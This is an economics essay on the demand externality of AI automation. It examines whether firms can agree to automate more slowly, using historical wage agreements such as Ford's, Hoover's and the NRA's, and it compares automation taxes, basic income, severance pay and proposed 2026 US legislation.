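Firms that lose customers through one another's layoffs would earn more if they all automated more slowly, so they have a reason to agree to do so. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that no such agreement would last. But in their model firms choose only once, whereas real companies face the same rivals year after year and can punish those that break the agreement.

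### Can a firm pay for its own customers?

In January 1914, Henry Ford raised the minimum pay of most workers at his Michigan car factory from about $2.34 to $5 a day. According to a popular story, he did this so that they could afford his cars, and so solved the problem alone.

Ford could not have recovered the cost of the raise by selling cars to its own workers. According to *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986), the company had about 14,000 workers in 1913 and made 248,307 cars. If every worker had bought a new car every year, they would have bought less than 6% of the output. The company expected the raise to cost $10 million in 1914, half of its projected profit. To earn that back from its workers, it would have needed them to spend the whole raise on Fords, and the cars would have had to cost nothing to make.

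Raff and Summers have a better explanation. Work at the factory was so dull and exhausting that more than 50,000 men left in 1913, an annual turnover of 370% in a workforce that averaged 13,623. A tenth of the workers were absent on a typical day. Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40% to 70%. Profits grew from $27 million in 1913 to $40 million in 1915.

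The raise does not explain all of this. Jobs were scarce in 1914, which discouraged people from quitting, and Ford was still improving its production methods. Raff and Summers also calculate that lower turnover saved only 6% to 19% of what the raise cost, so most of the benefit must have come from harder work and better morale. One foreman recalled that managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages and sped up the assembly lines. Raff later concluded in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988) that Ford was sharing its profits because it feared collective action by its workers.

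All these reasons apply to workers a company needs. They give it no reason to keep people whose tasks AI can do, because software doesn't quit or slow down in protest.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, no firm would voluntarily share profits with workers to support demand. With ten firms and the model's illustrative values, workers would spend 50 cents of each shared dollar on the industry's products. That spending would be split among all ten firms, so the firm that shared the dollar would get back only five cents. Each firm therefore does best by sharing nothing, whatever the others do.

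Owners might not gain even if every firm shared its profits, so profit sharing may not be the prisoner's dilemma that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare it to. The firms together would get back only 50 cents in sales for each dollar they gave away. They would come out ahead only if profit sharing also slowed automation enough to make up the other 50 cents.

### Agreements among some of the firms

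Suppose M of the N firms agree to choose the automation rate that maximizes their combined profit. They then take into account a share M/N of the demand loss, and their over-automation gap is

ℓ(1 − M/N)/k

The gap closes only if every firm joins. The firms outside the agreement automate as much as before.

The table shows results for ten firms, calculated from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formulas and illustrative values. Profit changes are measured from before automation, in wages per 100 tasks.

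| Firms in the agreement | Members' automation rate | Change in a member's profit | Change in an outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | +1.2 |
| 3 | 59.5% | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| 5 | 52.5% | +2.1 | +3.6 |
| 9 | 38.5% | +5.1 | +10.0 |
| 10 | 35% | +6.1 | – |

Even an agreement among half of the firms raises everyone's profit, but outsiders gain the most because they benefit from the members' restraint without giving up any savings. If all ten firms have joined, one that leaves raises its gain from 6.1 to 10, provided the other nine keep to the agreement. The same formulas imply that no agreement of more than three firms would last if members could leave freely, however many firms there are. In a large industry, such agreements would therefore achieve almost nothing.

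The firms could prevent this with a contract that takes effect only if all ten sign. A firm that refused would gain 1.2 instead of 10, so each would do best to sign. Large enough penalties for breaking the contract would make automating unprofitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that even costless negotiation would fail because automating remains a dominant strategy, but that applies only to promises nobody can enforce. They argue more convincingly that firms cannot write a contract with such penalties because they can't observe how much their rivals have automated. In an industry with thousands of firms, a single refusal would also stop the contract from taking effect.

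### When firms can punish a broken promise

Firms may not need a contract if they can punish each other later. Suppose the two firms in the earlier payoff example decide every year whether to automate. Each holds back as long as the other does, but if either automates, both automate forever.

A firm that keeps the agreement earns 80 a year. A firm that breaks it earns 100 in the first year and 60 in every later year, so it gains 20 once and then loses 20 a year. If δ is the value it puts on a dollar of next year's profit compared with a dollar now, it keeps the agreement if

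20 ≤ 20 × δ/(1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 0.5. With ten firms, the one that breaks the agreement gains 52 in the first year and still loses 20 a year afterwards, so δ must be at least 52/72, or about 0.72. For any number of firms, the requirement is

δ ≥ (s − ℓ/N) / (ℓ − ℓ/N)

As the number of firms grows, this threshold approaches s/ℓ, which is 0.75 in the example. A firm that values next year's profit 5% less than this year's has a δ of 0.95, so it would easily meet the requirement. The threat is also believable, because once the agreement fails, automating is each firm's most profitable choice.

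Repetition therefore considerably weakens Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's conclusion. Patient firms face something closer to a stag hunt, where talking to each other and building trust can help. Restraint still isn't guaranteed, because firms that expect the others to automate will automate from the start.

The calculation assumes that firms notice a violation within a year, but a company can hide automation by not replacing people who leave or by hiring a contractor that uses AI. With a δ of 0.95, the ten firms can sustain the agreement if they punish cheating within six years. But if AI costs 25 instead of 40, a firm gains more by cheating and loses less when the agreement collapses, so the others would have to respond within one year.

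Cheating is harder to notice when there are many firms. Among ten firms, one that automates costs each of the others 8 in sales. Among a thousand, it costs each of the others 0.08, a loss nobody could tell from an ordinary bad week. Even firms that did notice might ignore it, because ending the agreement would cost each of them 20 a year. But if they ignore one violation, other firms have less reason to keep to the agreement.

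Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that automation is largely irreversible, so punishment can't undo a violation. That alone doesn't defeat the threat, which is meant to deter firms from automating in the first place, and the calculation above already assumes that nobody rehires. Irreversibility matters more because it rules out milder punishments. Firms could recover from a misunderstanding if they were able to automate for three years and then return to the agreement, but if they can't rebuild their teams, one false alarm ends the agreement permanently.

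Falling AI prices also threaten the agreement. Once AI costs less than 20 in the example, firms earn more by all automating, so they no longer fear the end of the agreement. If everyone knows this will happen in five years, no firm has a reason to hold back in the fourth year, because there will be no agreement left to protect. The same reasoning then applies to the third year and each year before it, so no firm holds back even now. If the date is uncertain, ten firms with a δ of 0.95 can keep the agreement going only if the chance of AI becoming that cheap is below about 24% a year.

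### Why competition law stands in the way

An agreement to automate less would look much like a cartel to a competition authority. In the two-firm example, buyers pay 180 for a firm's output if the firms hold back and 100 if they automate.

Competition law in the US and the EU generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and agreements to hold back technology can also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Competition law mainly protects buyers, so protecting jobs may be a weak defense for an agreement to slow automation. Firms may legally watch each other and hold back without an agreement, but then each has to guess what the others intend.

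Fear of prosecution has pushed employers into secrecy before. *What - or Who - Started the Great Depression?* (Ohanian, 2009) describes the Special Conference Committee, through which General Motors, U.S. Steel and other large companies coordinated their labor policies for about two decades. The committee had no telephone listing, letterhead or bank account.

### Hoover's wage truce of 1929

The US government has twice organized employers to maintain purchasing power. The first attempt relied on promises. After the stock market crash of October 1929, President Herbert Hoover invited leading industrialists to the White House. They authorized him to announce that they would "not initiate any movement for wage reduction". The official statement, published with Hoover's *Telegram Inviting Industry and Labor Leaders to Conferences at the White House* (1929), gave the country's "consuming power"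 as one reason. Union leaders promised not to start new campaigns for higher wages. Two weeks later, Hoover made the same appeal to more than 400 business leaders.

Large companies kept this promise for almost two years. Rose (2010), in *Hoover's Truce*, found the dates of wage cuts for 13 of the 23 companies at the first meeting. Only one of the 13 cut its hourly wages before October 1931, about 26 months after the economy peaked. In the previous slump, most of these companies had cut wages within about 14 months. According to NC Anchor's *Disaster in the making*, Henry Ford even agreed to raise daily pay from $6 to $7. He cut wages in November 1931, soon after U.S. Steel and Bethlehem Steel did.

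But the promise covered hourly wages, not total pay. Ohanian reports that by September 1931, manufacturing employment had fallen by about 30% and the average workweek by about 20%. At a constant hourly wage, this would have cut factory workers' total pay by about 44%. Prices fell by much less, so workers as a group could buy far less even though companies had kept their promise. A similar promise about AI would have to cover total payroll, which is harder to maintain when sales are falling.

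It is unclear why companies kept the promise. As Rose points out, the wages at any one company are a trivial share of national purchasing power, so each had a reason to let the others keep wages up. Bad publicity may have deterred them from cutting wages, because newspapers followed the truce closely and Hoover publicly criticized companies that did. Ohanian argues that they complied because Hoover offered protection from unions in return. That protection would be what Olson calls a selective incentive, a private reward that depends on contributing.

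The meetings may also have made little difference. In Rose's sample of large companies, those that attended the first meeting waited almost three months longer to cut wages than those that did not. But without four companies that cut wages very early, the gap shrinks by more than half and could be due to chance. Industries with more representatives at the second meeting waited no longer than others. A delay that affected all companies equally would not show up in these comparisons, and Rose considers such a delay possible.

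Ohanian blames the truce for much of the Great Depression. Falling prices had raised the purchasing power of an hour's factory pay by more than 10% by late 1931, which made workers more expensive to employ. Ohanian's model implies that Hoover's program reduced output and hours worked by about 20%. In farming, which the program did not cover, wages fell by about 25% after adjusting for prices, while hours worked rose slightly.

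Rose's results make it hard to blame the meetings for so much damage. Even if high wages discouraged hiring, companies might have kept them high without Hoover. Ohanian's model also assumes that people consume or invest everything they earn, so it can't show whether companies would have lost customers by cutting wages earlier.

### The industry codes of 1933

The second attempt had the force of law. President Franklin Roosevelt argued that no employer acting alone, and no group smaller than a whole trade, could shorten working hours, pay a living wage and still survive competition. This is close to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result that only an agreement among all firms closes the gap. In a radio address reprinted as Teaching American History's *Radio Appeal for the NRA*, he told employers that if they all raised wages together, none would be hurt and each would gain "more buyers for his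 product".

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 suspended antitrust law and required each industry to write a code of fair competition. Besides regulating wages, the codes fixed prices, set production quotas and restricted the entry of new firms, according to VCU Libraries' *National Industrial Recovery Act (1933)*.

Roosevelt said in his *Message to Congress on the Gains under N.R.A.* (1935) that enforcement had not been a problem early in the law's life. But evasion spread during 1934, as firms found they could win business by undercutting the prices in their codes. The Supreme Court struck down the system in May 1935.

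Economists disagree about whether the codes helped. Ohanian and Harold Cole argue that Roosevelt's policies kept employment low by holding wages well above the level at which everyone could find work. In *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012), Gauti Eggertsson argues that the policies helped end the Depression. Interest rates were close to zero, so the central bank had little room to cut them, and people expected prices to keep falling. By pushing up wages and prices, the codes led people to expect inflation instead, which made borrowing cheaper in real terms and encouraged spending.

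The codes are a poor test of whether firms benefit by protecting their customers' incomes. Higher prices offset part of workers' wage gains. Industries also used the codes to limit competition, which can raise profits even if customers have no more to spend.

### Owners who hold shares in every firm

Firms might not need an agreement if the same people owned all of them. Large index funds hold shares in almost every listed company, so their investors lose money when one company takes sales from another. If firms acted in these investors' interests, they would consider some of the harm they do to each other.

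Suppose a firm values a dollar of another firm's profit at φ dollars of its own. Adding this to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model gives an over-automation gap of

(1 − φ) × ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

If φ is 0, firms ignore one another, as in the original model. If φ is 1, they behave like a single company and the gap disappears. At 0.5, the gap is half as wide as at 0, and firms forgo only a quarter as much profit.

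Common ownership can also harm workers. *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure* (Azar and Vives, 2021) models large firms that have power over both prices and wages, each acting for its shareholders in proportion to their holdings. When all the firms are in one industry, more common ownership makes them compete less. They hire fewer people, and real wages and the labour share fall.

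With several industries, an opposing effect appears. A firm that expands lowers its price, which leaves its customers with more to spend on other industries' products. Owners of the whole economy benefit from those sales too, so they may want firms to produce and hire more. Azar and Vives find that this effect can be the stronger one if people readily work more when wages rise and customers do not easily switch between products. Their model does not include automation, but the owners in it take spillovers between industries into account, much as they would have to do with the demand externality.

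Some evidence from airlines suggests that economy-wide owners behave differently. Azar and Vives (2021) found lower fares where the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, owned more of the competing airlines. Fares were higher where other shareholders owned several competitors. This fits the model, since cheap flights bring customers to hotels and other companies that index funds own. But this is a correlation and doesn't show that fund managers asked airlines to charge less.

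Fund managers also have little to gain from pressing companies to automate more slowly. If a manager charges 0.05% a year and raises the value of its clients' shares by $1 million, it earns an extra $500 a year. The clients keep nearly all of the gain, and investors in competing funds benefit without paying anything.

Investors who own shares across the whole economy may not want restraint, because they also own shares in the AI suppliers. In the earlier two-firm example, the suppliers gained as much as all the other businesses lost, so someone who owned an equal share of every business would lose nothing. Such an investor would have a financial reason to slow automation only if it lowered total profits, for example by discouraging investment.

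## Which policies would change a firm's decision?

Firms may be unable to hold one another to an agreement, but a government can change what each of them gains by automating. Many policies proposed for AI job losses instead make firms or workers richer or poorer by the same amount whether or not a firm automates its next task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas sort policies by whether they change the gain from automating, and concluded in March 2026 that only a tax on automation passes this test completely.

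### A tax on automated tasks

A firm acting alone stops automating when s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, while the firms' total profit is highest when s − ℓ − kα = 0. A tax on each automated task can charge the firm for the part of the demand loss that it ignores:

τ = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others.

In the earlier payoff example, the demand loss is 80, so the tax is 40 with two firms and 72 with ten. Without the tax, a firm gains 20 by automating with two firms and 52 with ten. The tax turns either gain into a loss of 20, the same amount each firm would lose if they all automated without the tax. So every firm keeps its workers, and none pays the tax.

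A tax of just over 52 would also stop the ten firms from automating, but only at AI's current cost of 40. If the cost fell to 25, they would automate despite the tax, even though each would end up 5 poorer once all had done so. The full tax of 72 would still stop them at that cost. If the cost fell to 10, the firms should automate, because the saving of 90 would exceed the demand loss. The full tax would let them do so, whereas a ban would still stop them.

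### Who gets the revenue?

When some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms still automate the easy ones and pay tax on them. With the illustrative values used throughout and very many firms, the tax is 35% of a wage per automated task. It cuts the automation rate from 70% to 35% and raises revenue equal to 12.25 wages per 100 tasks. That is twice the 6.1 wages that the firms gain by automating less, so owners are better off only if the government returns more than half of the revenue to them.

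The table shows three uses of the revenue, calculated from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formulas. Profits and incomes are in wages per 100 tasks.

| Policy | Automation rate | Change in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 70% | 0 | 51 |
| Tax, with the revenue spent outside the industry | 35% | −6.1 | 75.5 |
| Tax, with an equal refund to every firm | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Tax, with the revenue paid to displaced workers | 46.7% | 0 | 78.2 |

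The refund has to be the same for every firm. If firms that automated more got more back, the tax would have no effect.

In the last row, the tax on each task goes to the worker who used to do it. These workers then recover 53% of their lost wages instead of 30%, so other firms lose fewer sales with each layoff. The required tax falls from 35% of a wage to 23%, and firms can automate more without harming one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest paying displaced workers at first and spending more on retraining later, because generous payments might reduce the incentive to look for new work. If retraining succeeded, the tax would shrink over time.

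### Why profit taxes and basic income leave the choice unchanged

The next table shows one firm's profit in the two-firm example under each of three policies: a 25% tax on profits, a basic income that adds 40 to spending on the industry's products, and the automation tax.

| Policy | Both keep workers | Only this firm automates | Only the other automates | Both automate | Gain from automating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
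| None | 80 | 100 | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Profit tax of 25% | 60 | 75 | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Basic income | 100 | 120 | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Automation tax of 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | −20 |

The profit tax takes a quarter of whatever the firm earns, so the choice that is more profitable before tax is still more profitable after it. This is true of any rate below 100%, as long as the tax applies to profit after all costs. But real tax codes let companies deduct some costs faster than others, which can favor machines.

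A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have a job. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, it therefore raises each firm's sales by the same amount in every column. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that higher profits could attract new firms and so widen the over-automation gap, though usually not by much. They call basic income a complement to the automation tax, since it protects people's living standards while other policies address firms' incentives.

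### Does the result about basic income follow from its definition?

Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, argues in a guest essay for the newsletter Forward Future that the conclusion about basic income was built into the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas represent basic income as a constant, and a constant cannot change a firm's choice. In their model, severance pay and wage insurance can raise the income replacement rate, η, but basic income cannot. Santens thinks it would raise η too, because people with a guaranteed income can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn readers not to take their result as a verdict on every kind of basic income.

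Santens is right about the definition. Other firms lose whatever a worker stops spending after losing a job, and a payment that goes to everyone doesn't by itself change that amount. The argument therefore depends on whether the payment would help displaced workers earn more in their next jobs. Santens cites a study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, which found that Alaska's yearly dividend to residents increased part-time work and did not reduce employment. The study is good evidence that people don't stop working when they receive a small payment, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, but it doesn't show that the payment helps people who lose their jobs recover more of their pay.

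Basic income could also push firms towards automation. Santens expects it to help workers insist on better pay for jobs that machines can't do yet. If it also raised pay in jobs that AI can do, firms would save more by replacing those workers.

How a government pays for basic income matters more than either side acknowledges. Suppose each worker in the two-firm example pays a 20% tax on a wage of 100 and receives a basic income of 20. A worker still has 100 to spend with a job, and has 20 without one. A layoff now reduces the worker's income by 80 instead of 100, so the demand loss falls from 80 to 64. If both firms automate, each ends up only 4 poorer instead of 20, provided the government replaces the lost wage tax with money from outside the industry. So even a payment that is the same for everyone can reduce the harm if people with jobs pay for it. It would not slow automation, though,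 because each firm would bear only 32 in lost sales instead of 40, and would therefore gain 28 by automating instead of 20.

Santens wouldn't mind, because he wants automation to go as fast as is safe. He argues that automation, unlike pollution, does harm because people's incomes depend on their jobs, and that a dividend could reduce that dependence. The model partly supports this, since the gap closes if displaced workers get back all of their lost income.

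But the savings from automation could not pay for that. With the illustrative values and very many firms, displaced workers are left 49 wages short for every 100 tasks. Even if the government restored all of this income, profits would rise by only 24.5 wages, because firms also have to pay for AI and its integration. The saving on a task is smaller than the wage unless AI is free or produces more than the workers it replaces. Santens also proposes other sources of money, including taxes on land and financial transactions, and a national fund that would receive new shares from public companies every year.

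### Retraining, worker ownership and severance pay

Policies that help displaced workers earn more reduce the harm from each layoff. Like the basic income in the last example, they also make firms slightly more willing to automate. The table shows this for ten firms with the illustrative values.

| Policy | Automation rate | Joint optimum | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
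| Retraining that raises recovered wages from 30% to 65% | 68.3% | 52.5% | 15.8 |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% | 28.6 |
| Automation tax of 31.5% of a wage | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Retraining halves the gap by making more automation worthwhile for the firms as a group. If retraining works, it is a better way to close the gap than slowing firms down. The table assumes a very successful program and leaves out its cost.

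Worker ownership slows automation, but not by much. Beyond the joint optimum, each additional automated task lowers the industry's total profit. If workers own part of that profit, they spend less, which reduces sales further. Each firm therefore bears a little more of the harm it causes. Giving workers all the profits by law would make them much better off, but it would shrink the gap by only 3 points, because they would spend half of that money outside the industry and most of the rest at other firms.

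Severance pay affects the firm's choice more directly. Suppose the law in the two-firm example requires a payment of 40 to each displaced worker. The saving from automating falls from 60 to 20. The worker spends 80% of the payment on the industry's products, so the demand loss falls from 80 to 48, and the firm bears half of that, or 24. Automating would now cost the firm 4, so it keeps its worker. With ten firms, the payment would have to be about 57 to prevent automation.

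Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that severance workers win by bargaining cannot close the gap unless it replaces all the lost spending. But when they calculate the joint optimum, they count severance as a cost to firms and don't count the automation tax as one. If we treat both as transfers, compulsory severance is an automation tax paid straight to the displaced worker, as in the last row of the earlier table on revenue.

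It covers only people whom a firm dismisses, so an employer can avoid paying by not replacing those who leave or by hiring fewer graduates. The payroll data suggest that AI has mostly affected young workers in these ways so far.

### Other reasons to slow automation

Economists have several arguments for slowing automation that don't involve lost customers. These arguments differ in who loses and in whether the problem would exist with only one firm.

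| Reason | Who loses | Would it arise with a single firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Other firms lose sales | Owners and workers | No |
| Displaced workers cannot borrow | Displaced workers | Yes |
| Automation increases inequality | Workers whom machines can replace | Yes |
| Taxes favor machines over people | Workers and the public budget | Yes |
| Junior workers stop learning | Workers, over their whole careers | Much less |

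Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi model the borrowing problem in *Inefficient Automation* (2025), mentioned earlier. Displaced workers cannot borrow against their future pay while they change occupations, so income now is worth much more to them than income later. Firms ignore this when they automate, which cuts these workers' income now and raises output later. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should slow automation while workers change occupations, even if it doesn't care about inequality. If it could get enough money to these workers in the meantime, it would no longer have this reason to slow automation.

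In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider a robot tax as a way to reduce inequality. Governments tax people according to their income, not their occupation, so they cannot easily compensate only those whose work robots can do. A tax on robots supports these workers' wages but makes production less efficient, so Guerreiro and colleagues would keep it only while people too old to change occupations are still working. As they retire, and younger people choose occupations with robots in mind, the best tax falls to zero.

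In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning use evidence on how robots affect high and low wages to estimate that the best tax on robots is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also show that the best tax can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax is far larger than Costinot and Werning's. In their illustration, AI costs 30% of a wage and the tax is 35% of a wage, so the tax more than doubles the price of AI. The two taxes differ partly because Costinot and Werning use estimates from real labor markets, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas choose values for how much displaced workers earn and where they spend it.

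Another argument is that governments already encourage automation by accident. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the US taxes labor at an effective rate of more than 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5% since the 2017 tax reform. If a person could do a job for 100 before tax, the employer would pay 125 with tax. A machine that costs 119 before tax would cost just under 125 with tax, so the employer would choose the machine even though it uses more resources than the person. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that better-balanced taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

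In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue of options for lawmakers, Ramzanali (2026) warns that automation could reduce federal revenue even while the economy grows, because about three quarters of that revenue comes from taxes on labor. Equalizing the taxes on people and machines has a practical advantage over an automation tax, because nobody has to decide which tasks a machine has taken over.

The loss of on-the-job learning is the problem most like the demand externality. In many professions, people become experts by doing simple work first. A junior lawyer, for example, reviews contracts for years before advising clients. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI takes over that work. The skills are useful throughout an industry, so training juniors also benefits other firms that might later hire them. A firm doesn't count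 the loss of that benefit when it decides to automate junior tasks.

In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, workers learn faster when people do more of the tasks, and skilled workers eventually become managers, who use AI to create new tasks. The same price of AI can therefore lead to two outcomes. In one, skilled managers create plenty of work for juniors, who become skilled managers themselves. In the other, firms automate most junior work, and the next managers know too little to create much new work. Cheaper AI improves learning in the first case and reduces it in the second. Firms' profits are nearly the same in both, so owners would have little reason to ask for a change.

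The paper recommends taxing the profits that firms make from tasks done by AI and subsidizing the creation of new tasks at the same rate. Unlike the general profit tax in the two-firm example, this tax changes the firm's choice, because profits from tasks done by people stay untaxed. The rate depends on how much society gains from learning. With the paper's example values, it is about 14% if those gains make junior workers effectively 5% cheaper for society than for their employer. A tax on AI itself could backfire, because it would also raise the cost to managers of creating new work.

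### Can a government measure automation?

The most obvious practical problem with an automation tax is deciding what to tax. A company that replaces ten claims handlers with AI has clearly automated their tasks. It is harder to classify a company that keeps all ten and uses AI to double its business, or a new company that never employed any. A tax based on falling headcount would also hit firms that were just losing customers.

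Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax authority can demand information that rival firms cannot, including payroll records and receipts for AI services. They also argue that an inexact tax can still help, because the profit lost to over-automation grows with the square of the gap. In their illustration, a tax half the right size would recover three quarters of that profit.

That is reassuring only if the government sets the tax too low rather than too high. A tax twice the right size would stop all automation and forgo as much profit as having no tax. This mistake is easy to make because the demand loss, ℓ, depends on how much displaced workers will earn in future. Suppose the government expects them to recover 30% of their wages and taxes each task at 35% of a wage, but they recover 75%, as the Pennsylvania workers did. The right tax would have been 12.5%. At 35%, firms would automate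 too little, and the forgone profit would be 2.5 wages per 100 tasks, compared with 0.8 without any tax. A cautious government would start with a low rate and raise it if displaced workers were slow to find new jobs.

The government also has to decide whose lost sales to count. For customer support companies, whose workers spend their wages on other industries' products, a tax based only on the industry's own lost sales would be close to zero. To correct the harm to other industries, the rate would have to reflect lost sales throughout the economy.

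Companies could respond to an automation tax by moving the work abroad. An American insurer might hire a foreign contractor that processes claims with AI, and the US would lose the jobs and the tax revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, like the ones governments have designed for carbon emissions. A border charge would be harder to apply to insurance claims than to steel, because nobody can tell from a processed claim how much of the work AI did. Coordination has its own collective action problem. If people in a small country buy mostly imported goods, foreign firms lose much of the demand when automation cuts wages there, so the country's government has less reason to tax automation.

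The objection about productivity is more serious, because the tax would be highest for the AI that benefits customers most. In the basic model the tax doesn't reduce output, but only because AI there does exactly what a worker did. If AI produces more than a worker, firms also automate to win customers from one another, and the tax that maximizes their joint profit has to be higher. A government would set a lower tax if it counted buyers' gains from lower prices, and a higher one if it also cared about workers' incomes.

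The best reply is that a correctly set tax delays only automation that saves less money than it destroys in sales, so the AI that saves the most still spreads.

All of this assumes that automating is a dominant strategy. If firms automate only because they expect others to, temporary support for employment may be enough, without a permanent tax.

### What lawmakers have proposed

In 2017, the European Parliament rejected a proposed robot tax, and South Korea reduced a tax deduction for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called the Korean change the first robot tax, although it only made an existing subsidy less generous.

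The main US bills of 2026 would tax AI companies instead of the employers that use AI to replace people. In August, three House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

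A 3% token tax would hardly change an employer's decision. If AI costs 30% of a wage and suppliers pass the whole tax on to customers, the tax adds less than 1% of a wage to the cost of a task. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration with very many firms, the automation rate would fall from 70% to about 69%. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax, but even that would reduce the rate only to 67%. A token tax also applies equally to AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them.

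The bill would do more through its spending, which would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care. Those jobs would raise the income replacement rate if displaced workers took them. One provision comes closer to an automation tax. According to Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that runs an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would have to decide what counts as reducing workforce costs, and an automation tax has the same problem of definition.

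In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks. A worker unemployed for a year would recover at least 37.5% of a year's pay, more than the 30% in the illustration.

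Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would give the government half of each large AI company. The tax wouldn't change a firm's decision to automate, because the firm would pay the same price for AI as before. It could still reduce the harm, since part of what firms pay AI suppliers would return to the public as dividends. Sanders had not found a co-sponsor by late September.

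Other proposals focus on workers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many recent bills would create training programs. One bipartisan House proposal would refund 30% of what companies spend teaching employees to work with AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year. In October, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to extend unemployment benefits. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that they could last 52 weeks instead of the usual maximum of 26 once unemployment reached 8.5%. That would support spending when many people are looking for work at once and recover the least of their lost income. But the threshold is about twice October's unemployment rate, so firms could lose many customers before the longer benefits began. Wyden has also proposed a tax on data centers, with some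 of the revenue going to displaced workers.

States have gone further on disclosure than Congress has on taxes. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, describes three sets of rules:

- California passed a law in September 2026 that requires employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law takes effect in July 2027.
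- Connecticut has required employers since October 2026 to report whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology.
- New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025. In the year after the change, no employer cited AI.

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed that companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Giella quotes employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb as saying of New York's question that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

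Disclosure does not change what a firm gains by automating, unless bad publicity drives away customers or staff. It could provide some of the information needed for a tax, but New York's experience suggests that employers' own answers won't be enough, even when their answers have no consequences for them. If a "yes" led to a tax bill, employers would have a stronger reason to answer "no", so tax officials would need to check the answers against payrolls and spending on AI.
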